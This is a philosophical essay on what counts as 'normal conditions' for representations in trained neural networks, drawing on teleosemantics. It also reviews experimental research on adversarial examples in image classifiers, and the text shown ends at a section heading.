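Cummins tells a story about a tribe that needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that the tribe's children practise on shrews, and one child, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse and would not recognize one. Cummins aims the story at a theory of Fodor's, but it also bears on normal conditions. He holds that the symbol in Broomhilda's head represents mice, not shrews, because the purpose of the training was to catch a mouse.

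Developers might train a classifier on bright stock photographs to find dogs in dark, grainy footage from an animal shelter's security camera. If normal conditions are the ones the designers intended, the shelter footage is normal, even though it had no effect on the network's weights.

That seems too generous, because designers could intend a classifier to work in total darkness, and darkness would then be a normal condition for it. Millikan's Normal conditions, by contrast, are those in which a device's method actually succeeded at some point. The designers' purpose may still help to settle what the output is *about*, as it does with Broomhilda's mice, but it cannot make conditions Normal if the method never worked in them.

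### What made the features informative

The remaining candidate is whatever circumstances made the features kept in training informative about the label. For the texture unit, this means that most dogs but few cats had the furry texture, the fur faced the camera, there was enough light, the lens resolved the pattern, and nobody had painted or pasted it on.

This is the closest of the four to Millikan's own notion, which is based on the past occasions that explain selection. In a network, those occasions are the images on which using the feature lowered the loss.

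Whether conditions are normal does not depend on how common they are. Cummins writes that a Normal Case "need not be the usual case at all". The dog on the surfboard meets the conditions as long as its fur is visible. If a faulty camera blurs nine in ten of the shelter's pictures, the blurred pictures fail the conditions even though blur is usual there. Some of the training images may fail them too. If 30 of the thousand were too blurred to show any fur, the texture unit's performance on those 30 does not explain why training kept it.

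One may object that carrying information is a statistical matter, since it depends on how often dogs appear. In the original training set of 500 dogs and 500 cats, the texture raised the odds that an animal was a dog from 1:1 to 19:1. In a cattery where 1 animal in 1,000 is a dog, the texture would still multiply the odds by 19 if it were as common on each kind of animal as before, but this would only raise them from 1:999 to 19:999. About 98 in 100 of the network's "dog" classifications would then be false.

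The distribution has changed enormously, but the link between dogs and the texture hasn't, so I think that conditions are still normal for the texture unit and that its errors in the cattery are like the vervets' many false alarms. The network's output, however, is a probability of 0.95 whenever it finds the texture, which was right only because half of the training animals were dogs. In the cattery the right probability is about 0.02. An even mix of dogs and other animals is therefore a Normal condition for the output's value but not for the unit's firing, so two states of one network can have different Normal conditions.

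An input's rarity therefore doesn't make conditions abnormal. A hairless dog is rare, and the network will call it a cat because it lacks the texture. But training included 25 dogs without the texture and still reinforced the network's method, so the mistake is an ordinary error under normal conditions. To attribute it to abnormal conditions, an engineer would have to find something that broke the link between dogs and the texture.

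The drawback of this account is that we can't apply it without knowing which features the network uses. We know this for the toy classifier because we built the example around one texture. But in a network like StopSignDetector, the relevant property may be too complicated for anyone to grasp. There will still be a fact about which circumstances made that property informative, but it may be that nobody can identify those circumstances.

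### Five inputs

The table applies each candidate to five inputs. "Normal" means that the background conditions hold, whether or not the network gives the right answer.

| Input | Training images only | Training distribution | Intended use | What made the features informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training photograph of a dog, labelled "cat" by mistake | Normal | Normal, if such slips are a regular part of the data | The photograph is normal; its label plays no part in use | The photograph is normal, but the label breaks the link to dogs |
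| Unusual held-out photograph: a dog on a surfboard | Not normal | Normal, unless a threshold excludes it | Normal | Normal, if the fur is visible |
| Photograph from a new camera or country | Not normal | Not normal, if all the data came from elsewhere | Normal, if the designers planned for it | Normal, if the camera resolves the fur and the local dogs have it |
| Dog photograph with imperceptible changes that flip the verdict | Not normal | Unclear | Not normal in a photo album; normal for a filter meant to resist attack | Not normal, if the changes add or remove a pattern the network relies on |
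| Nonsense pattern that the network calls "dog" | Not normal | Not normal | Not normal | Not normal |

The candidates agree only about the nonsense pattern and disagree most about the new camera. If normal conditions are those of the training distribution, whether the new camera counts as normal depends on where the developers got their pictures. If they are those of the intended use, it depends on what the developers planned. On the last candidate, it depends on facts about optics and about dogs.

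The training distribution doesn't clearly determine whether conditions are normal for the perturbed photograph, because "a draw from the distribution" can mean two things. It can mean a picture produced by the developers' sampling procedure, which rules out the perturbed photograph because an attacker made it. It can also mean any picture about as probable as those the procedure produces. The perturbed photograph may well count in this second sense, since cameras add faint noise to every picture and the altered version may be no less probable than the original.

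Mislabelled training data separates the candidates differently, because the fault is in the label, not the picture. Suppose the annotators wrote "cat" on 10 of the 475 photographs of dogs with the texture. Of the 500 textured images, 465 are now labelled "dog" and 35 "cat". At the start of training, when the network gives every image a probability of 0.5, these images contribute a total of −0.5 × 465 + 0.5 × 35 = −215 to the gradient for the unit's weight, compared with −225 without the mislabelling. The weight still grows, and the output for textured images settles at 0.93 instead of 0.95. The 10 mislabelled photographs slowed the weight's growth, so they don't help explain why it grew.

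A large network can also memorize a labeling error. Some of its weights may then have the values they do because producing "cat" for one photograph of a dog lowered the loss. If normal conditions are simply the training images, that output is a success under normal conditions. If the labels were there to record which animal was in the picture, it is a failure, because that label was wrong. The second verdict seems better to me, because otherwise no training label could count as a mistake, and developers go to some trouble to find such mistakes.

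Differences between sources of photographs can greatly affect a classifier's accuracy. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test pictures for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny labelled images, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of labelled photographs. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. The classifiers they tested lost between 3 and 15 percentage points of accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 pictures and between 11 and 14 on the new ImageNet pictures. The researchers meant to draw from the same distribution as before, and they did not try to fool the classifiers. If specialists trying to sample a distribution again can miss it by this much, it is hard to use that distribution to decide which inputs are normal.

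### Dretske's learning period

In his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske used time, rather than circumstances, to separate the cases that fix a state's content from those that can be errors. A state gets its content during a learning period and can be triggered falsely afterwards. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, describes a child who learns what a bird is from examples of birds and other things, with feedback. By the end, a structure in the child's head responds to the information that something is a bird. If the child then sees an airplane and says "bird", the airplane has triggered that structure and the child has a false belief. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, quotes a condition from the book that during learning someone takes "special care" to make the signals strong enough to deliver the information.

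This closely resembles how a classifier is trained on positive and negative examples, given feedback and later released. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections Fodor raised to the proposal. One is that learning has no principled end. Children use a new word both correctly and incorrectly for a long time, and no particular day separates learning the word from knowing it.

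This objection largely fails for a network with frozen weights, because learning ended with the last update, and the developers' records will show when that was. The developers may have stopped for an arbitrary reason, such as running out of money, but the date does not depend on what any state of the network means. If they then chose among several saved versions by testing them on held-out images, that choice was a last round of selection, which also has a date.

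Cummins raises a related objection, which freezing does not resolve. Dretske requires a state to be a *perfect* indicator during learning, but organisms seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. If only perfect learning counts, there may be no learning at all. This is the requirement that excluded "dog" as the content of the texture unit. A network that memorizes its training set gets every image in it right, but it would not satisfy Dretske either, because he requires the dependence to be lawful. If your phone happens to ring whenever two strangers talk to each other, purely by coincidence, the ringing carries no information about them. A match between a network's state and an annotator's mistake is a similar coincidence.

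Dretske's definition of indication also assumes stable background conditions, which he calls *channel conditions*. A voltmeter carries information about voltage even though its spring could break, because we treat the spring's being intact as a fixed condition. He admits that the choice of which conditions to treat as fixed is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic. So the learning period does not replace an account of normal conditions, since Dretske needs one to say what the state indicated during learning.

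Fodor's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose a student learns to use an inner symbol for dogs, finishes training, and then sees a fox, which triggers the symbol. We want to call this a mistake. But if the fox had appeared on the last day of training, it would have triggered the symbol then too, so we could just as well say that the student learned a symbol for dogs or foxes and is right about the fox.

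Freezing the weights makes this objection stronger. The last update usually changes each weight very slightly, and afterwards the network applies the same calculation to every input. A fox that triggers the texture unit a day after training ends would almost certainly have triggered it a day before training ended.

Dretske's defender can reply that a fox in the training set would have had the label "not a dog", and the feedback would have corrected the network. In the toy classifier, adding one textured fox with that label to the 500 textured images lowers the output for such images only from 0.95 to 475/501, or about 0.948, so the network would still classify the fox as a dog. It would take more than 450 such foxes to bring the output below one half, and that would be a very different training set. The reply also relies on an annotator who knows that foxes are not dogs, and so on someone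 whose thoughts already have content. Fodor objected for this reason to appealing to the teacher's intentions in the student's case, although the objection has less force for a network, because its annotators' thoughts can get their content in some other way.

It is better to ask which causes shaped the state than which would have triggered it. Jesse Prinz's theory includes a condition of this sort. According to Artiga (2012), who traces the idea to Dretske's learning period, Prinz holds that a concept means X only if X was its *incipient cause*, meaning that X caused the concept to come into existence. No fox helped form the texture unit, so its content does not include foxes. The 25 cats with the texture are harder to exclude, because they were in the training set and triggered the unit there. Appealing to selection handles them better than appealing to origins alone, because the textured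 cats pushed the unit's weight down, so the unit has its place in the network despite them.

Unlike a frozen network, a spam filter that retrains each night on its users' corrections never finishes training, so Fodor's complaint about the end of learning applies again. One way to deal with it is to follow Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith, who tie a biological trait's function to *recent* selection. They do this to allow for cases like penguins' flippers, which no longer have the function of flight even though penguins have them partly because their ancestors' forelimbs were good for flying. The filter's Normal conditions would then be the ones that explain why its weights survived its recent updates. If a dog classifier keeps learning, photographs from a new camera will be outside its Normal conditions until enough labelled pictures from that camera have shaped its weights.

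It is hard to say how recent is recent enough. A weight might have lowered the loss six months ago and had no effect on any update since. Schwartz, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses in its entry on teleological theories, suggests that a trait with no current variation keeps its function as long as it is still adaptive. The same could hold for a weight that still helps the network get things right. There would then be no exact date on which a state's content changes, but biological functions also change gradually. More worryingly, some errors could disappear without anyone correcting them. If users keep accepting "dog" as the label for foxes, and the network learns from their acceptance, the state may come to represent anything that is either a dog or a fox, and calling a fox "dog" would no longer be an error.

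### Can a network be wrong every time?

A teleosemantic theory can easily allow that a network is often wrong, but it is less clear whether a network could be wrong every time under the conditions that shaped it. Mendelovici's case of colour experience raises the same question about minds. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) says that a representation *reliably misrepresents* if it attributes a property to things that mostly or always lack it, and would do so again in the same kinds of circumstances. Such errors can be useful. Even if nothing is really red, you can find your car in a car park because it looks red every time. Likewise, tasting foods as sweet or bitter helps you tell sugar from poison, even if nothing is really sweet or bitter.

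Mendelovici argues that since reliable errors are useful, they should also be stable from one generation to the next. But teleosemantics allows them only after the environment changes, and even then only temporarily, because selection will gradually make the state represent whatever it now usefully corresponds to.

Artiga replies in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics* that the theory allows for more reliable error than this suggests. A cockroach runs when tiny hairs on its body respond to fast-moving air. The hairs' response probably represents a predator, but most of the time there isn't one. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle surrounded by large circles looks smaller than an identical one surrounded by small circles. The error happens every time, as a by-product of a system that usually gets size right. A toad that grows up in a laboratory and sees only moving pellets will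 misrepresent them all its life.

Artiga accepts that the theory rules out one case, in which a state represents one property but a different property explains why selection favoured the mechanism that produces the state. He doesn't count this as an objection, because it only restates the theory. His reply shows that the theory is consistent, but Mendelovici's complaint was that a theory of content should not by itself decide whether colours, say, exist. Artiga answers that scientists often infer that a thing existed in the past from a mechanism for responding to it. For example, critics of the claim that humans evolved a fear of spiders point out that only 0.1 per cent of the 35,000 kinds of spider are poisonous, and so assume that the fear could have evolved only if there were enough dangerous spiders. The inference is reasonable for spiders but less convincing for colours, where the dispute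 is over what the experience represents.

Networks can make most of the errors that Artiga describes. Like the cockroach's hairs, the texture unit in the cattery is usually wrong even in normal conditions. A dog classifier installed in a toy shop is like the laboratory toad, because it may call every furry toy a dog and never see a real one. Mendelovici raises the difficulty that errors caused by a change of surroundings will not last, because selection gives the state a new content. Freezing the weights removes this difficulty. The network is not trained any further, so it can go on calling toys dogs for as long as the shop runs it, unless we think that the shop's decision to keep it gives it a new function.

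The case that Artiga accepts as impossible for evolved states may be possible in a network. Suppose that someone who believes in witches trains a classifier on the records of a seventeenth-century witch-finder. Each record contains a portrait and a label, "witch" or "not a witch", which the witch-finder chose by looking for a certain kind of mole. The network learns to detect the mole, and on new portraits from the same village it gives the labels that the witch-finder would have given. If the output gets its content from what the labels were for, it represents people as witches, not as having moles, even though detecting the mole explains why training kept the weights. No one in the village is a witch, so every "witch" output is false in the same conditions that shaped the network.

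A teleosemanticist can accept this because the output gets its content from people. Mendelovici limits her argument to representations that get their content directly from what they track, and allows for complex ones built from simpler parts. The believer's idea of a witch could be one of these, combining the ideas of a person, harm and unusual power, even though no witch ever existed to explain it. The unit inside the network has no such source of content. It responds to the mole, and on a teleosemantic theory it represents the mole and is usually right.

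The meaning of "witch" depends on the believer's purpose in training the network. If a historian had trained the same network on the same records to predict the witch-finder's decisions, the weights could be identical, but "witch" would mean that the witch-finder would have condemned this person, and the output would usually be true.

Consistent mislabelling produces a more ordinary version of the same error. Suppose the annotators of a collection of pet images mistook every dog of one breed for a cat. A network with enough capacity will learn to label that breed "cat" with low loss. The conditions under which it learns this are normal by every standard in the table, except perhaps the one that requires a link between labels and dogs. If the same annotators also labelled the held-out images, the test will count each of these mistakes as correct.

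## What do the experiments on adversarial examples show?

When a tiny change to a photograph makes a classifier label it differently, the change may have added or removed a pattern that the network learned because it correlated with the label, or it may have exploited an irregularity in that network's weights that has nothing to do with the label. Which of these happened affects whether the altered picture still meets the conditions that made the network's features informative. Since 2019, researchers have tried to distinguish the two cases, mostly by training new networks on altered pictures and testing them on ordinary ones.

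### How a small change can flip a verdict

In the best-known example, a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda. After a change to the pixels that people can't see, the same network labels it a gibbon. Cameron Buckner, a philosopher who reviewed this research for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, also describes a pair of patterned glasses. When a female researcher wore them, a face-recognition network identified her as a male colleague 88 per cent of the time. Adversarial changes can therefore be visible, as the glasses are, but most experiments use faint ones because their size is easy to define and limit.

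Let x be the list of a picture's pixel values, y its correct label and L the loss. An *adversarial perturbation* is a list of changes δ, one for each pixel value, such that

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and L(x + δ, y) > L(x, y),

where the loss rises far enough to change the verdict. Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the whole change and ε is the limit on it. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, add that a person would still classify the altered picture correctly. This condition does not appear in the formula. Researchers choose a small ε in the hope of satisfying it.

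Researchers commonly measure the size of a change in two ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. If the values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, an L∞ limit of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight steps. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, or 3,072 values. If the change is spread evenly, an L2 limit of 0.5 lets each value move by 0.5/√3072, or about 0.009, which is a little over two steps.

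Such small changes can matter because there are so many of them. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, begins with a classifier that multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If every value can change by ε, the total can change by nε times the average size of a weight. For 3,072 values, an ε of 8/255 and an average weight size of 0.1, the total can change by about 9.6, although each value changes by only about 3 per cent of its range. Random noise of the same size changes the total much less, because most of its contributions cancel. The survey also reports that linear and quadratic classifiers tolerate random changes larger than the worst-case change by a factor proportional to √n.

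The survey also gives a geometrical argument that accurate classifiers cannot avoid the problem. Suppose the data are random points on a unit sphere in n dimensions, and a point's class depends on whether it lies north or south of the equator. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so its squared height above the equator averages 1/n. With a million dimensions, at least 99.9 per cent of points lie within about 0.03 of the equator, so a small push can move almost any of them across it.

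However, a point that crosses the equator really changes class, whereas the altered panda is still a panda. Photographs are also not spread evenly over a sphere, and researchers have trained networks that withstand many small perturbations. High dimension helps explain why small changes can have large effects, but it doesn't explain which changes alter a given network's classification.

### Useful features and robust features

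Buckner notes that a picture altered to fool one network often gets the same wrong label from other networks with different weights and training pictures. This would be hard to explain if the cause were overfitting, in which a network learns accidents of its particular training set. Overfitting is an example of the kind of network flaw that many early explanations blamed for adversarial examples.

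Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the altered patterns are often real evidence about the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that its average over the training distribution is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, let y be +1 for one and −1 for the other. A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label, that is, if for some ρ above zero

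E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the training distribution. It is *robustly useful* if some correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation of every picture, so that for some γ above zero

E[inf y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ,

where inf is the lowest value that any permitted δ can produce. A *useful, non-robust feature* meets the first condition, but its correlation with the label does not survive the perturbations.

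The furry texture from the toy classifier illustrates the definitions. Let f be +1 when a picture has the texture and −1 when it doesn't, and let y be +1 for dogs. The product y · f is +1 for 950 of the thousand pictures and −1 for the other 50, so the texture's usefulness is 0.9. If no permitted change can add or remove the texture, its robust usefulness is also 0.9. But if the texture is so faint that an attacker can add it to or erase it from any picture, the attacker can make y · f equal to −1 every time, and the robust usefulness falls to −1.

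Ordinary training does not distinguish between these two textures, because its loss depends only on how well a feature predicts the label in unaltered pictures. Whether a feature is robust also depends on which changes we permit, since with a large enough ε an attacker could paint a thick coat of fur onto a cat.

### Learning from pictures that look mislabelled

If adversarial perturbations contain useful features, a new network should be able to learn from the perturbations alone. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues first trained a network in the ordinary way. They perturbed each training picture until this network gave it a chosen wrong label, keeping the L2 size of the change within 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and then replaced the picture's correct label with the wrong one. Finally, they trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

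Nearly all of the new training set looks mislabelled to a person. For example, a photograph that still looks like a dog might be labelled "frog".

The researchers chose the wrong labels in two ways. In one version, they picked a label at random for each picture. In the other, they gave each picture the label of the next class on the list, so dogs were labelled "frog" and frogs were labelled "horse". They used CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

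| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, labels moved to the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 43.7 per cent result is more remarkable than the 63.3 per cent result because the visible evidence in that version was misleading. A network that recognized dogs by their visible shape would have learned to call them frogs, and would have been wrong about every ordinary dog.

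Ilyas and colleagues also found that the network gave the next label on the list for 16.2 per cent of the test pictures, so it had learned something from the visible shapes, but less than from the perturbations. About 40 per cent of its answers matched neither label.

A control experiment used perturbations made with a network trained to resist attack. Accuracy on the correct labels fell to 5.8 per cent, and 65.5 per cent of the answers were the next label on the list. The effect therefore depends on perturbations that exploit the features of an ordinary network, and perturbing pictures and moving their labels is not enough to produce it.

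### Learning without the fragile patterns

The reverse experiment tries to remove the non-robust features from the data and see whether ordinary training then gives a robust network. It starts with *adversarial training*, in which developers train a network on perturbed pictures with their correct labels. In place of the ordinary loss, they minimize

E[max L(x + δ, y)],

where max is the highest loss found among the permitted perturbations. A feature that an attacker can reverse is of little help in lowering this loss.

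Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to make a "robust dataset". For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted it until the robust network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the training picture. They gave the adjusted picture the training picture's label. Only features that the robust network used should then predict the label in the new dataset. The researchers also made a "non-robust dataset" in the same way from an ordinary network, then trained new networks on each dataset without showing them any adversarial examples.

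*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker perturbs each one within a set limit. These are the results for CIFAR-10, with L2 limits.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
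| Ordinary training, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training pictures raised robust accuracy at the smaller limit from 4.49 to 48.20 per cent. That is good evidence that the data contribute to adversarial vulnerability. But the network trained on the robust dataset was still far less robust than the network used to make that dataset.

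Later work has made this result look weaker. A measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit, because a stronger attack may succeed where a weaker one failed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, to test networks trained on robust datasets. At an L2 limit of 0.5, they measured a robust accuracy of 18.93 per cent, not far below the original figure. When they built robust datasets for L∞ perturbations and trained networks without labels, robust accuracy fell as low as 0.23 per cent.

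In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with an L∞ limit of 8/255. Adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 61.6 per cent, while ordinary training on a robust dataset gave 2.0 per cent. They trace the gap to non-robust features that remained in the supposedly robust dataset. If they are right, the original experiment reduced these features but did not remove them.

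The 61.6 per cent comes from a network that Crawford and colleagues trained for comparison, so others may well have done better. It doesn't show that robustness has declined since the 70.90 per cent of 2019, because this test allowed larger changes. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 is a change of about 1.74 in the L2 norm, more than three times the 2019 limit. Even so, a network trained to resist these changes got more than a third of the test pictures wrong under attack. Bastounis and colleagues report that attackers have generally been more successful than defenders.

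### Did the second network just copy the first?

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on these experiments. Ilyas's group replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

Eric Wallace pointed out that the wrong labels in the first experiment were the outputs of a network trained on correctly labelled pictures, so they were not arbitrary. Training a new network on another network's outputs is a familiar technique called *distillation*, and it can pass on what the old network had learned even when the pictures are strange. Wallace showed that a network could learn something about handwritten digits from pictures of clothes labelled by a digit-reading network.

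Engstrom and colleagues accept that information passed from the first network to the second. But in some of their experiments the second network had a different design, so it could not have copied the first network's weights. They argue that it could learn which features go with which labels. In these pictures, the non-robust features were the ones that went with the new labels. The second network would have done badly on ordinary photographs if those features had been useless there.

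This seems a good reply, though Wallace's comment affects what the experiment shows. The evidence for non-robust features comes from the behaviour of networks, not from direct examination of photographs, and a perturbation can reveal only features that the first network had already picked up.

Gabriel Goh raised a different worry, that robust features might leak into the perturbations. Suppose a visible feature has the value +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by only 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the labels, but the attacker then pushes each picture towards its new label. A cat relabelled "cat" now has the value 1.1, a cat relabelled "dog" 0.9, a dog relabelled "cat" −0.9 and a dog relabelled "dog" −1.1. If the labels are also coded as +1 for cat and −1 for dog, the average product of feature and new label is 0.1, so a network could learn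 a little from the visible feature.

Moving every label to the next class largely prevents this leakage. In the two-class example, every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog is labelled "cat". The average product is then −0.9, so the visible feature points strongly in the wrong direction. Leakage may therefore explain part of the 63.3 per cent, but not the 43.7 per cent.

### Ensembles and containments

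Goh also described two ways in which a feature can be useful and non-robust, which he called *ensembles* and *containments*.

An ensemble combines many weak clues. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a picture is on average 0.01 higher for dogs than the midpoint and 0.01 lower for cats, with independent random variation of about 0.2. A single value does carry information about the label, but it predicts the label correctly only about 52 per cent of the time, and nobody would notice the difference by looking at one pixel. Averaging all the values gives the right label more than 99 per cent of the time, because the random variation mostly cancels. But an attacker who shifts every value by just over 0.02, or about five steps on a 0-to-255 scale, can make the average indicate the wrong animal.

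A containment mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. Suppose we add the furry-texture reading to a reading of a faint pattern that has nothing to do with dogs or cats. The sum still correlates with the label because of the texture, but an attacker can reverse that correlation by changing the faint pattern without changing the fur. The sum is therefore a useful, non-robust feature by the formal definition, even though its only useful part is robust.

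Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that this exposes a weakness in the definition, but they argue that containments cannot explain their results. If the attacker had changed only the useless part, the dogs relabelled "frog" would have kept their useful part. A new network would have learned to connect that part with "frog" and misclassified ordinary dogs. The networks' success suggests that the attack changed something informative.

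### Adversarial examples with nothing to teach

Preetum Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples carry no useful feature. He altered pictures in ways that fooled one network but did not fool other networks trained in the same way. When he trained a new network on the altered pictures with their wrong labels, it did not learn to classify ordinary pictures.

This is also evidence against the simplest version of Wallace's explanation. Nakkiran's labels matched the first network's outputs, just as those of Ilyas and colleagues did, but they did not transfer its ability to the second network. Labels from a trained network are therefore not enough, and the content of the perturbations also matters.

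Nakkiran also constructed a data set of coloured squares on which standard networks were not adversarially vulnerable unless they overfitted or some of the labels were wrong. Here the vulnerability came from flaws in training. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they did not mean to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, although the title of the original paper suggests it. They claim that fixing the bugs would not get rid of adversarial examples, because networks would still use fragile features that predict the label.

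Crawford and colleagues have since tried to measure how common the two kinds are. For each network they attacked, they trained four others that differed only in their random starting weights, then compared the average output of the four on the original picture and on the altered one. Their measure is 1 if the alteration changes that average about as much as replacing the original with an ordinary picture from the target class would. It is close to 0 if the alteration changes only the attacked network's classification, and they call such a picture an *adversarial bug*.

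The two kinds of adversarial example behave differently when someone flips, crops, slightly rotates or recolours the picture, as the developers had done during training. The network still gave ordinary ones the attacker's label 95.1 per cent of the time, but it did so for only 3.9 per cent of those built not to transfer, and went back to the correct label for 85.7 per cent of them.

In networks with ordinary training, many of the successful attacks with very small perturbations were bugs. Above a certain perturbation size, most successful attacks used features that the other four networks shared. Adversarial training protected against bugs at small perturbation sizes, and on CIFAR-10 attacks could not change the shared features much until the limit reached about 32/255. Sharpness-Aware Minimization, a training method that favours weights whose near neighbours also have a low loss, protected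 specifically against bugs.

Crawford and colleagues expect the two kinds to lie on a continuum. Their measure assumes that when four networks of the same design share a pattern, they do so because the pattern predicts the label. But the networks might instead share a weakness that comes from how such networks store what they learn.

### Useful for what?

Ilyas and colleagues measured a feature's usefulness by how well it predicts a label. Li and colleagues asked whether the same features help when a network learns without labels, using three such methods. In *contrastive learning*, a network learns to respond alike to two altered versions of the same picture. In *masked image modelling*, it fills in missing parts of a picture. A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise. Li and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on each network's internal activity to see how much the network had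 learned about the classes.

Each score was the accuracy from training on a robust or non-robust dataset, divided by the accuracy from training on the original pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across four training objectives, including ordinary training with labels, was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. In the 2019 experiments, the two kinds of dataset had given similar accuracies when training used labels.

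Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained with different objectives, even when the networks had the same design, but transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training, rather than "real" features.

These results are compatible with the original experiments, since a feature can predict labels very well and be of little use for filling in missing patches. A faint watermark can help someone tell genuine banknotes from forged ones, but it would not help them draw the portrait on the note. Li and colleagues do show that we can't infer from a pattern's success at labelling that it captures much else about what is in the picture. They also extracted non-robust features from the networks trained without labels, and those transferred poorly too.

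### More features than dimensions

More recent explanations concern how a network stores what it has learned. Researchers often treat the activity of a layer, which is a list of numbers, as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A "feature" is then a direction in that space, not a function of the picture as it was for Ilyas and colleagues. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but a network can use many more if they are only nearly at right angles. This is called *superposition*.

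Overlap causes interference, because activating one feature also slightly activates others. Ordinary pictures activate only a few features at a time, so the interference stays small. Suppose a target feature has an overlap of 0.05 with each of 100 others. If an ordinary picture fully activates three of them, they add 3 × 0.05, or 0.15, to the target. An attacker who activates each of the 100 by only 0.1 can add 100 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5, without directly activating the target.

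Stevinson and colleagues tested this in small artificial networks, where they could control the overlap and calculate the best possible perturbation from it. The perturbations that an attack found closely matched the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means identical directions and about 0 means unrelated ones). The share of attacks that transferred between separately trained networks rose from 5 per cent when the networks arranged their features very differently to 98 per cent when the arrangements were very similar.

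Adversarial examples may transfer because networks trained on similar data overlap their features in similar ways, rather than because the perturbation contains a pattern that predicts the label. If the four companion networks that Crawford and colleagues used share such an arrangement, that could also make the measure high.

Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted patterns in image classifiers, mostly after adding a narrow layer that forced the features to overlap. Features also overlap in ordinary networks such as ResNet-18, a common ImageNet classifier that chooses among 1,000 classes using a layer with 512 dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and present it as an addition to the older explanations.

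In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. There were exceptions, such as a drop in vulnerability when features shared dimensions in opposite pairs, so vulnerability doesn't depend only on the amount of superposition.

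Nobody has a direct way to measure superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis used a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, which tries to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. It rebuilt the activity of ResNet-18 networks more accurately when they had adversarial training, which suggests that their features overlapped less. In a late layer, an ordinary picture activated about 126 of the autoencoder's features on average, compared with about 351 for a strongly attacked one. But Gorton and Lewis could not change the superposition in ResNet-18 to test its effect on robustness, so they can't say how much of the network's vulnerability superposition causes.

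An explanation based on superposition must also account for the networks that learned from apparently mislabelled pictures. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations activate interfering combinations of individually useful features, and that a new network can learn from these. If so, the explanations based on superposition and on non-robust features would be compatible, but they did not test this.

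### What people see in altered pictures

By definition, a successful perturbation does not change the verdict people reach after studying a picture, but it may still influence their quick judgements. Buckner reports that in 2018 Elsayed and colleagues made perturbed pictures that could fool people who had only a limited time to look.

In 2019, Zhou and Firestone showed people adversarial examples made by several methods and asked them to choose, from a list, the label a computer was most likely to have given. People picked the computer's label well above chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the networks may be modelling human judgements of similarity, but had never learned to distinguish looking like something from appearing to be that thing, as when a cloud looks like a dog but doesn't appear to be one.

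This study provides less evidence about faint perturbations than it may seem to. Some methods for making adversarial examples produce abstract patterns or add visible patches, and a person may see why a computer would call a striped pattern a school bus. Guessing a computer's label is also a different task from saying what is in the picture. Buckner himself thinks at least some of the patterns networks respond to may be artefacts of processing, like lens flare in a photograph. Neither study shows that someone with time to look at the altered panda would take it for a gibbon.

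## Is an adversarial example a misrepresentation or a correct detection?

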